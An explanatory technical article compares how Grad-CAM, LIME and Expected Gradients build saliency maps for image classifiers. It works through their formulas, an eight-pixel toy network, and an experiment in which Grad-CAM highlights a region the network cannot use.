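# How Grad-CAM, LIME and Expected Gradients distort explanations of the same image classification

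## How Grad-CAM, LIME and Expected Gradients turn one decision into a map

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel or region of a picture by its importance to one decision of a classifier. The classifier, usually a neural network, takes in a picture and returns a number for every label it can assign, such as "greyhound", "soup bowl" or "pneumonia". Those numbers don't show which part of the picture mattered, so people draw saliency maps, usually as heatmaps laid over the original. Three common methods are Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), both from 2016, and Expected Gradients, from 2019. They routinely produce different maps for the same network and picture.

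*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) shows a chest radiograph beside three maps of the same classifier decision, one each from Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP. Expected Gradients belongs to the SHAP family. The classifier, DenseNet-121, had correctly flagged a lesion, and a radiologist had drawn a box around it. These kinds of maps are easy to tell apart even without captions, because Grad-CAM produces soft blobs, LIME produces patches like jigsaw pieces, and gradient-based SHAP methods produce a fine speckle.

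The maps differ in more than texture. The study measured how strongly each map concentrated its attribution (the number a method assigns to a pixel, region or grid cell) on the chest. When DenseNet-121's decisions were ranked by this measure, Grad-CAM and SHAP produced fairly similar orders, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.79, where 1 would be perfect agreement. LIME's correlations with the other two ranged from 0.06 to 0.45.

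Artefacts account for part of this kind of disagreement. An artefact is a visible feature of a saliency map that comes from the method or the network's layout, not from evidence the classifier used. Artefacts are easy to confuse with features that correctly show the classifier relying on the wrong thing, which are much more useful. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, deliberately built a classifier that relied on the wrong thing. They trained it to separate wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. A map that marks the snow and not the dog in a photograph of a misclassified husky therefore correctly shows what the classifier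 used.

Most cases are less clear. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog guarding a book, which the network VGG-16 labelled "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. Grad-CAM marked only the area of the book. The network may have picked up something there, or Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong place, and we cannot tell which from the map alone. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, had the same problem when they looked for ways to score attribution methods. No empirical test they could think of separated the network's errors from the method's. One way to make progress is to work through each method's arithmetic and see which features of a map it can produce by itself.

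### Scores, feature maps and gradients

The number to explain is normally the class score, which is the classifier's output for one class before softmax. Softmax converts the scores of all classes into probabilities that add up to 1. A network with 1,000 classes computes 1,000 class scores for every picture, and each score can have its own map.

Most of the networks discussed here are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input and records how strongly the patch at each position matches each filter's pattern. Each filter produces a grid of these values, called a feature map. Filters in the first layer work directly on the image's colours. Filters in later layers work on the previous layer's feature maps, so they can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, such as parts of objects.

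A filter's stride is how far it moves at each step. A stride of 2 halves the grid in each direction, and pooling layers shrink it in the same way by reducing each small block of values to one. After five halvings, a photograph 224 pixels wide becomes a grid 7 cells wide, with one cell for every 32 pixels. Each cell's receptive field, the part of the input image that can influence it, is generally larger than that 32-pixel square, because the patches overlap and widen from layer to layer.

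Grad-CAM and Expected Gradients also need gradients. The gradient of the class score with respect to one number, such as a pixel's brightness, is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising the pixel's brightness by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, the gradient is about 3. A single backward pass through the network (backpropagation) computes the gradients for all pixels, or for all cells of a feature map.

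### Grad-CAM

In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) stop the backward pass at the last convolutional layer, which they regarded as the best compromise. Its filters respond to object parts, and its feature maps keep the spatial layout that the fully connected layers at the end of many networks discard.

Write $A^k$ for the $k$-th feature map of that layer, $A^k_{ij}$ for its value in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in the grid, and $y^c$ for the class score of class $c$. The first step averages the gradient over each feature map:

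$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

Each feature map thus receives one weight, however much the gradient varies from cell to cell. The second step multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds them all up, and sets negative totals to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces a small grid, 14 × 14 cells for the VGG network in the original paper. The last step, upsampling, enlarges the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cell values with a smooth blend. For display, software commonly rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

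Grad-CAM discards negative cells because, Selvaraju and colleagues argue, they probably belong to other classes in the picture. They found that maps which kept these cells sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located objects less well. In their main example, the same network classifies a photograph of a cat and a dog. The map for "tiger cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog, and the map for "boxer" does the reverse.

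The sum is exact for networks such as ResNet, where the layers after the last feature maps only average each map and combine the averages linearly. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is then the network's own weight for that feature map, up to a constant factor. Before the zeroing step, the cells plus the network's constant term add up to the class score. Grad-CAM on such a network coincides with an older method, Class Activation Mapping, and *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), which tested a ResNet-34, notes that this is true of its Grad-CAM maps. VGG has several fully connected layers after its grid, so the sum is not exact there, and the weights are only a linear approximation to everything after the grid.

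Grad-CAM's averaging and enlargement both distort the map. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) identifies the averaging as the cause of highlights in places the network did not use. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) traces visible square blocks to the 7 × 7 grid that Grad-CAM enlarges.

### LIME

LIME explains a classifier by querying it with altered images. It needs no gradients or access to the network's internals, so it can explain any classifier. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) describes the image version with its default settings.

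LIME first cuts the picture into segments (also called superpixels), which are patches of pixels of similar colour and position that it switches on or off as one unit. The default algorithm, quickshift, groups pixels by three colour coordinates and two position coordinates, and typically produces roughly 100 segments. LIME then makes altered copies of the picture, 1,000 by default. In each copy, every segment has a 50% chance of staying on, which leaves it unchanged. If it is switched off, all its pixels take on the segment's mean colour. The original paper greyed out these segments instead. The classifier processes every copy, which gives a table with one row per copy, listing which segments were on and the classifier's output.

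To this table LIME fits a surrogate model, a simple linear model with one coefficient per segment. It picks the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n}\pi_n\Big(f(x_n)-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{nj}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $f(x_n)$ is the classifier's output for copy $n$, and $z_{nj}$ is 1 if segment $j$ is on in that copy and 0 if it is off. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the attribution of segment $j$. The term with $\lambda$ discourages large coefficients; with 1,000 copies and about 100 segments, Garreau and Mardaoui treat it as negligible. The weight $\pi_n$ makes copies that resemble the original count for more:

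$$\pi_n=\exp\!\Big(\frac{-d_n^2}{2\nu^2}\Big),\qquad d_n=1-\sqrt{\text{share of segments on}}$$

with a width $\nu$ of 0.25 by default.

These weights make the surrogate "local", but they fall more gradually than the word suggests. A copy with a tenth of its segments off gets a weight of 0.98, one with half off gets 0.50, and one with nine tenths off gets 0.02. Fair coins hardly ever turn off as few as a tenth of the segments or as many as nine tenths. With 100 segments, about 95% of the copies have between 40 and 60 off, with weights between 0.67 and 0.34. So the surrogate mostly describes how the classifier behaves on pictures with about half of their content blanked out, rather than on pictures close to the one the user asked about.

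Garreau and Mardaoui also worked out the values that the coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. Without the distance weights, a segment's value is the classifier's average output over copies that show the segment, minus its average output over copies that hide it. The coefficient is therefore positive if the segment tends to raise the output and negative if it tends to lower it. The default display highlights the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

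LIME assumes that a linear model fits the classifier's outputs reasonably well, but it may not. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", a rule that no pattern of segments switched on and off can express. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) did this for each image and took the fit into account when interpreting the map. Even a surrogate that fits well gives every pixel in a segment the same attribution, so the map follows the outlines of the segments even when the evidence has a different shape.

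### From Integrated Gradients to Expected Gradients

Expected Gradients extends Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed because plain gradients can miss inputs that matter. They illustrate the problem with a toy network whose output equals its single input $x$ until $x$ reaches 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, because a small change in $x$ does not change the output. This would suggest that the input does not matter, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 if $x$ were 0.

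Integrated Gradients gets around this with a reference image $x'$, an image against which the method compares the input; the literature often calls it a baseline. The method fades from the reference image to the actual picture in a straight line, collects the gradient at every stage, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

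Here $i$ runs over the pixel values and $t$ is the position along the fade. In the toy network with a reference of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the way and 0 for the second. The average is ½, the total change is 2, and the attribution comes to 1, exactly the amount by which the output rose. That is no coincidence. Integrated Gradients has a property called completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to a difference between two outputs:

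$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=f(x)-f(x')$$

Someone still has to pick the reference image. For object recognition Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black one, on which networks typically give a score near zero. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, object that the choice is often arbitrary, and that with a black reference a black pixel can never count as important, because $x_i-x'_i$ is zero. Their solution was to drop the single reference and average over many, drawn from a dataset $D$:

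$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;t\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Expected Gradients draws a random image from the training data, called the reference, and a random number $t$ between 0 and 1. It blends the input with the reference, so that at $t = 0.3$ the network receives 30% input and 70% reference. It computes the gradient of the class score for that blend and multiplies it pixel by pixel by the difference between input and reference. It then repeats this with new draws and averages the results. Completeness holds in a modified form: the attributions add up to the class score for the input minus the average class score over the reference images. If the input scores 8 and the references average 1, the map sums to 7.

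Erion and colleagues also wanted a method that needed less computation than Integrated Gradients, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per picture and reference. They wanted to compute attributions during training so that they could penalise networks whose maps looked wrong. Because the Expected Gradients formula is an average, one random draw per picture at each training step was enough for this. They used 100 draws for the finished maps in their figures.

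In Expected Gradients, artefacts can come from either the pixel's difference from the reference images or the gradient. A pixel's attribution shrinks as its colour approaches those of the references. The gradient passes back through every strided layer and can have a regular dotted pattern by the time it reaches the pixels.

### GradientSHAP, the same formula in software

Most users run Expected Gradients by calling a library function, where the method is usually named GradientSHAP. SHAP refers to Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, which the method approximates under simplifying assumptions. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) treats the two names as synonyms. That is fair for the core formula, but the implementations differ in their details.

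The Python library SHAP describes its GradientExplainer as expected gradients. It draws references from a user-supplied background dataset, takes 200 samples by default and adds no noise. Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, also picks a random reference and a random point on the path, but takes only 5 samples by default. In R, innsight's *Expected Gradients* function takes 50, and if the user supplies no references, it uses a single input of zeros, which turns the method into a randomly sampled Integrated Gradients. All of these are estimates, so two runs with different random draws give somewhat different maps, and completeness holds only approximately.

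The only real difference between GradientSHAP and the published Expected Gradients formula is added noise. Captum's *algorithms comparison matrix* describes GradientSHAP as expected gradients with Gaussian noise added to the input, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) defines it the same way. But Captum's code sets the noise level to zero by default, so a user who leaves the settings alone gets plain Expected Gradients with very few samples. "GradientSHAP" reported without its settings could therefore refer to either version. Captum also has a switch that omits the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$. The result is then an average of gradients, with no guarantee about what the values add up to.

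### What the numbers mean

"There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", write Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that ends in a checklist of the choices researchers ought to report. For the three methods here, the choices and the resulting numbers are these:

| | Grad-CAM | LIME | Expected Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number per | grid cell of the chosen layer | segment | pixel (one per colour channel) |
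| Meaning | weighted sum of filter responses in that cell | approximate change in output when the segment is visible | share of the gap between this output and the average output on the references |
| Negative values | removed | possible, but hidden in the default display | possible |
| The user chooses | layer, scaling for display | segmentation, replacement colour, number of copies, distance width, number of segments to show | reference images, number of samples, noise, how to merge the colour channels |

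Grad-CAM works on any convolutional layer. Earlier layers have a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps became much worse at separating one class from another as they moved towards those layers. The rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 always gives the brightest cell a 1, even where the evidence is weak, so brightness is not comparable between two pictures.

The methods may explain different quantities. Grad-CAM starts from the class score, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues defined LIME for the probability. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of 5 and 0, and hiding a segment lowers the 5 to a 4. The class score drops by a fifth, but the probability only falls from 99.3% to 98.2%. LIME's coefficients for a confident classifier can therefore be tiny where a score-based method shows a substantial effect. The probability can also change because another class's score changes,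 even if the score that Grad-CAM explains stays the same.

A map can also hide whether a region counts for or against the class. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* built its LIME maps from the absolute values of the coefficients, so a segment that counts against the class is as bright as one that counts equally strongly for it. Grad-CAM instead sets negative cells to zero.

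## A worked example: eight pixels explained three ways

This section uses an invented example small enough to check by hand. The image is a strip of eight pixels, and the network is so simple that we know which pixel decides the score.

Researchers test explanation methods on tiny models for the same reason. Garreau and Mardaoui worked through linear models and simple shape detectors before turning to deep networks, because we can hardly trust a method on complicated models if it fails on the simplest ones. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) applies a similar analysis to a linear model with a "suppressor", an input that carries no information about the class by itself but helps the model cancel noise in another input. LIME gives the suppressor a non-zero weight. That is a mistake if a map should mark what is related to the class, but not if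 it should mark what the model uses, which is the standard here.

### The picture and the network

The eight pixels have these brightness values, where 0 is black and 1 is white:

$$x=(0,\;0,\;1,\;1,\;0.9,\;0.9,\;0.8,\;0.8)$$

The object is the white pair, pixels 3 and 4. The background is black to its left and light grey to its right.

The network has two layers. The first has a single filter, one pixel wide, that copies the brightness of whatever pixel it lands on. Its stride is 2, so it reads pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7 and skips the others. This gives a feature map with four cells:

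$$A=(0,\;1,\;0.9,\;0.8)$$

The second layer multiplies these cells by the weights 0, 1, 0 and 0 and adds up the results. The class score is therefore the second cell, which is pixel 3, and it equals 1.

The score would still be 1 if we turned pixel 4 black or repainted the whole background, so a correct map marks only pixel 3. That is just half of the object, so a map that marks both white pixels would look better to most people, but it would overstate what the network used.

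Real networks also have layers that skip part of their input. *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) points out that the original ResNet contains filters one cell wide with a stride of 2, which ignore three-quarters of their input.

### Grad-CAM: a copy of the picture

The score rises one for one with the second cell and doesn't react to the others, so the gradients are (0, 1, 0, 0). Their average is the feature map's weight:

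$$\alpha=\frac{0+1+0+0}{4}=0.25$$

Grad-CAM multiplies the whole feature map by that weight:

$$0.25\times(0,\;1,\;0.9,\;0.8)=(0,\;0.25,\;0.225,\;0.2)$$

None of the values are negative, so ReLU changes nothing. Rescaling the map so that its brightest cell is 1 gives (0, 1, 0.9, 0.8). The two grey background cells reach 90% and 80% of the maximum, although the network gives them a weight of zero. Background stays dark on the map only where it was already dark in the picture.

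The gradients contained the right answer, but averaging them discarded their positions. With one feature map and a positive weight, Grad-CAM can only return that feature map, brighter or dimmer. Draelos and Carin describe the general case, in which each feature map enters the sum with its pattern intact, or with all its signs flipped if its weight is negative. Real networks have hundreds of feature maps, and their patterns can partly cancel, so the copying is usually less obvious.

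We still have to enlarge the map from four cells to eight pixels. If we give each cell's value to both of its pixels, we get (0, 0, 1, 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8), which is the original picture.

Bilinear interpolation, the usual choice, makes things slightly worse. It commonly treats a cell's value as sitting at the midpoint of the two pixels the cell covers, and blends neighbouring cells in between:

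$$(0,\;0.25,\;0.75,\;0.975,\;0.925,\;0.875,\;0.825,\;0.8)$$

Pixel 3 now gets 0.75 because the blend includes the black cell to its left. The peak moves to pixel 4, which the network never uses. Even the farthest background pixel is brighter than the pixel that determined the score.

One remedy is to skip the averaging and multiply each cell by its own gradient. This gives (0 × 0, 1 × 1, 0 × 0.9, 0 × 0.8), or (0, 1, 0, 0), which is correct. Draelos and Carin published this version as HiResCAM. The resulting map still has to be enlarged, so some credit spreads to pixel 4, but the grey background beyond the neighbouring cells stays dark.

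Averaging the gradients can also hide pixels that affect the score. Suppose the score were pixel 3 minus pixel 5, which is 0.1. The gradients would be (0, 1, −1, 0) and their average would be zero, so Grad-CAM would return a blank map even though the score depends on two pixels. Multiplying each cell's value by its own gradient instead gives (0, 1, −0.9, 0), which adds up to the score.

The Grad-CAM map would be correct, though, for a different network whose score is the average of all four cells, 0.675. Every gradient is then 0.25, so their average is also 0.25, and Grad-CAM produces the same map as before. For this network, the map's values of 0, 0.25, 0.225 and 0.2 are the cells' actual contributions, and they add up to 0.675. The same map can therefore be correct for one network and wrong for another, and a reader can't tell which from the map alone.

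ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet are averaging networks of this kind. Draelos and Carin prove that in these networks, Grad-CAM and the cell-by-cell version give identical maps at the last convolutional layer, after rescaling. The toy network is closer to VGG, where later layers can treat each position differently. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) reports the same kind of false highlight in a trained VGG-like network.

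### Expected Gradients: one dot, or nothing

Expected Gradients uses the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels themselves, which are 1 for pixel 3 and 0 for the other seven. Because the score is linear, these gradients stay the same however we blend the picture with a reference, so only the differences between the picture and the references need averaging.

Take two reference images whose third pixels are 0 and 0.5. Their other pixels can have any values, since a gradient of zero cancels whatever difference they make. Pixel 3 receives

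$$\frac{(1-0)\times 1+(1-0.5)\times 1}{2}=0.75$$

and every other pixel receives 0. The completeness rule holds: the picture scores 1, the references score 0.25 on average, and the map adds up to the difference, 0.75.

The result is a single dot on a two-pixel object. The map is correct, though it looks like a fragment or noise. It has a gap at pixel 4 because the stride skips that pixel, so changing it would do nothing.

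Now suppose pixel 3 is white in every reference image. The difference is 1 − 1 = 0, so the decisive pixel gets no attribution and the whole map is blank. Completeness still holds, because the picture and the references all score 1, so the attributions should sum to zero. Adding up the attributions helps check whether the method has taken enough samples, but it can't detect this problem.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives a medical example of the same problem. Suppose a model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's level is 0. A reference of all zeros gives blood sugar an importance of zero, although that level would be fatal. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, since Expected Gradients explains why a picture scores higher than its references, and there is nothing to explain when it doesn't. But most people who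 look at a saliency map aren't trying to find out why the picture scored higher than a set of references.

### LIME: four pixels for the price of one

Suppose LIME's segmentation step cuts the strip into {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5, 6} and {7, 8}. The middle segment joins the white object to the nearest grey background, which is plausible because 1 and 0.9 are similar shades. Three segments allow only eight on-off combinations.

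We first use black as the replacement colour. If we hide the middle segment and keep the other two, the network receives (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8) and returns 0. Across all eight combinations, the score is 1 whenever the middle segment is visible and 0 whenever it is hidden. A surrogate model with the coefficients 0, 1 and 0 fits these scores perfectly. LIME's distance weights make no difference because there are no errors to weight.

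The map is therefore (0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0). LIME finds the right segment but highlights all four of its pixels. Two of them are background, and the network doesn't use one of the two object pixels. LIME can't do any better with these segments because it never changes pixel 3 without also changing pixels 4, 5 and 6.

By default, LIME fills a hidden segment with its mean colour, which here is (1 + 1 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 4 = 0.95. Hiding the segment now changes pixel 3 from 1 to 0.95, so the score falls by only 0.05. The segment's coefficient drops from 1 to 0.05, even though the network and the picture are the same as before.

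Garreau and Mardaoui derived the general rule for linear scores. If $w_u$ is the network's weight for pixel $u$ and $\bar{x}_u$ is the replacement value, the coefficient of segment $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in \text{segment } j} w_u\,(x_u-\bar{x}_u)$$

This has the same form as Expected Gradients, with the replacement colour in the role of the reference image, so it also gives no credit to pixels that match the replacement. A better segmentation can make this worse. If LIME had segmented the object exactly, as {3, 4}, the mean colour would be pure white, so hiding the segment would change nothing and its coefficient would be 0. Segmentation algorithms group pixels into patches of uniform colour, which a mean-colour fill alters least.

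In the toy example, a segment with a coefficient of 0.05 would still rank first, since the others have 0. In real pictures, more segments have nonzero coefficients. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, explained a photograph that a network had classified as "band-aid". They tried eight ways of choosing the replacement colour, including black, the segment's mean and the mean of the neighbouring segments. None of them ranked the band-aid as the most important segment, although the network's gradients suggested that it mattered. They attribute such failures partly to similar colours and partly to the outline of a filled segment, which can reveal what was there.

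These calculations ignore regularisation, the penalty on large coefficients. With 1,000 copies and LIME's default penalty, it would lower the coefficient of 1 by only about 1%. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) makes the same simplification. But Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, argue that the penalty can dominate the fit and push all coefficients towards zero. The disagreement arises from how quickly the distance weights fall. In Tan and colleagues' formula, a copy with half of 20 segments hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so small that the penalty almost entirely determines the fit. The toy example uses the formula that Garreau and Mardaoui take from the default software, which gives that copy a weight of 0.5.

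### The maps side by side

The Grad-CAM rows are rescaled relative to the grid's brightest cell, and the rows marked "copied" repeat each cell's value for both of its pixels. The other maps keep their original values.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Object | – | – | yes | yes | – | – | – | – |
| **Used by the network** | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
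| Grad-CAM, copied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Grad-CAM, bilinear | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.975 | 0.925 | 0.875 | 0.825 | 0.8 |
| Cell by cell, copied | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients, references 0 and 0.5 at pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Gradients, all references 1 at pixel 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, black fill | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
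| LIME, mean-colour fill | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

### What eight pixels leave out

Most filters in real networks are wider than one pixel, so they overlap. With a width of 3 and a stride of 2, neighbouring filters would share pixels 3 and 5, while pixel 4 would fall under only one filter. Pixel 4 would then affect the score, but through fewer routes than its neighbours. The gradient could therefore be uneven where the toy example has a gap.

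Real networks are also nonlinear. Suppose the score were twice the value of pixel 3, capped at 1. At a brightness of 1 the gradient is then zero, and Grad-CAM returns a blank map, as if the picture contained no evidence. Expected Gradients, with the same two references, still gives pixel 3 an attribution of 0.5 because some of its blends are dark enough to fall below the cap. LIME gives the middle segment 1 with a black fill but 0 with a mean-colour fill, which only lowers pixel 3 to 0.95, still above the 0.5 at which the cap takes effect.

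Finally, the example uses exact averages, whereas software draws random samples. Captum draws five by default. Each draw would pick one of the two references and contribute either 1 or 0.5 to pixel 3, which could end up with 0.7 or 0.8 but never the correct 0.75. The other pixels would stay at zero. In real networks pixels rarely do, so the noise can spread over the whole map. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that Expected Gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients to settle, since it averages over references as well as over the fade.

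LIME has no sampling noise in the toy example, because any batch of copies that varies enough to separate the segments' effects gives the same perfect fit. On a real photograph, Tan and colleagues ran LIME twice with 16,384 copies each time, changing only the random seed. The overlap between the two explanations was below 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical.

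## Background that Grad-CAM highlights although the network cannot use it

An eight-pixel network proves only that Grad-CAM can highlight background that has a weight of zero. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much this happens in a full-size network trained on photographs. They disconnected part of the picture so that the network could not use it, so any highlight there had to be false.

### A network with a blind strip

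The network is a modified VGG16, which has five blocks of convolutional layers followed by three fully connected layers. It omits VGG16's last pooling layer, which leaves 256 feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. Each unit in the first fully connected layer has its own weight for every cell of every feature map. The weights for the bottom nine rows of cells were fixed at zero while the network was trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

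The nine disconnected rows make up 64% of the grid, but the network loses only 24% of the image because receptive fields overlap. The lowest connected row is the fifth from the top. Its cells have receptive fields 196 pixels high, centred near pixel row 72, so they reach down to row 170. No connected cell reaches the 54 pixel rows below that. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this strip the dead zone, because nothing in it can change any class score.

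The network still classifies photographs reasonably well. Its top prediction was correct for 66.5% of the validation photographs, compared with 71.5% for the same network trained without the mask. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 87.0% of the photographs, compared with 90.4% without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues think the drop in accuracy is small because ImageNet photographs usually have their subject in the middle.

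Each test picture contains two animals of the same kind, one above the other, so that Grad-CAM might highlight the one in the dead zone. The pictures form two sets of 100, covering the same 100 animal classes. For STACK-MIX, the researchers joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class, which leaves a visible seam. For STACK-GEN, they asked the image generator DALL·E 3 for a photo of one animal stacked on top of another, then cropped the picture so that one of them lay mostly in the dead zone.

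### How much of the strip lights up

The measure compares the size of the map inside the dead zone with the size of the whole map:

$$\mu=\frac{\lVert \text{map in pixel rows 171 to 224}\rVert_2}{\lVert \text{whole map}\rVert_2}$$

The double bars stand for the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. A correct map scores 0. A flat map, with the same value everywhere, would score √(54/224) ≈ 0.49. The table below gives these scores multiplied by 100, as in the paper, so the flat map's score becomes 49.

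| Method | How it weights a feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | average gradient, with strongly activated cells counting for more | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | average of the positive gradients, rescaled | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | fall in the score after deleting the feature map | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Score-CAM | score of the picture after masking it with the feature map | 19.9 | 18.5 |
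| Opti-CAM | weights tuned to give the masked picture a high score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | ignores the class and shows the main pattern the feature maps share | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | separate gradient for each cell | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *Flat map, for comparison* | – | 49 | 49 |

A Grad-CAM map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared values in the dead zone (0.227² ≈ 0.05), compared with 24% for a flat map. So Grad-CAM mostly highlights the part of the picture that the network can use. But the scores vary a lot between pictures (the paper gives 22.7 ± 13.4), and a map that scores 36 has 13% of its squared values in the dead zone.

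The measure probably understates the problem. The sixth to tenth rows of cells are as disconnected as the rows below them, but the pixels under them can still affect the output through cells higher up, so the measure doesn't count false highlights there. Blur from enlarging the grid can't explain the result, because interpolation spreads the values of the connected cells down to pixel row 88 at most, and the dead zone starts at row 171.

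Gradients don't cause this problem. Ablation-CAM uses none and still scores 21.0. It deletes a whole feature map and records how far the class score falls, which is about as direct a test of that map's importance as possible. Like Grad-CAM, though, it then applies a single weight to the entire map.

### One weight for a whole feature map

The convolutional filters slide over the whole picture, including the dead zone, so a filter that responds to fur responds to both animals. The network uses only the response to the upper animal, because the weights in the dead zone are zero. Grad-CAM averages the gradients of both regions into one positive number and multiplies the whole feature map by it, so it highlights both animals.

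If this explanation is correct, false highlights should mostly appear on things that resemble the real evidence. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) had already found this pattern in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and gave each one its own classifier at the end of the network, with no connection to the other three. The top-left and bottom-right photographs showed the same class. When they used Grad-CAM to explain the top-left classifier's score, the highlights were concentrated on both of these photographs, although only the top-left one could affect the score. Layer-CAM, a related method that doesn't average the gradients, did not have this problem.

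This suggests that the stacked animals are close to a worst case. A dead zone full of sky or carpet would activate fewer of the filters that matter for "tabby cat", so Grad-CAM would probably score lower.

Neither Expected Gradients nor LIME makes this mistake. The gradient of the class score with respect to a pixel in the dead zone is zero, so Expected Gradients leaves the strip blank. Rao and colleagues confirmed this for its parent method, Integrated Gradients, which gave the disconnected photographs no attribution when they applied it to the pixels. Hiding a segment inside the strip never changes the output, so LIME's coefficient for that segment should approach zero as the number of copies grows. A segment that straddles the border could still carry some attribution into the strip.

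### A theorem about untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight unseen regions in a much simpler, untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, a max-pooling layer (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and a single linear layer that outputs the score. The linear weights for the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. All other weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\tau$.

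The first step of the proof is to compute Grad-CAM's weight for one feature map, which is the sum of that map's linear weights divided by its number of cells. This weight is therefore random, as likely to be negative as positive, and is the same for the upper and lower halves.

With the filters held fixed, a cell's value on the map before the ReLU is the sum of the filters' responses in that cell, each multiplied by a random weight. This sum is also normally distributed around zero, and its spread grows with the size of the responses. Grad-CAM then sets negative sums to zero, which makes the average positive. If the sum has standard deviation $s$, this average is $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,s$.

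The last step finds a lower limit for the size of the filters' responses, which gives the theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\;\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2$$

$L_{ij}$ is Grad-CAM's value for the cell in row $i$ and column $j$, $h\times w$ is the size of the feature maps before pooling, $h'\times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the patch of the picture under the cell. The bound is useful only for more than 20 filters, but that threshold comes from a loose inequality in the last step. The average is positive for any number of filters, as long as the patch isn't completely black.

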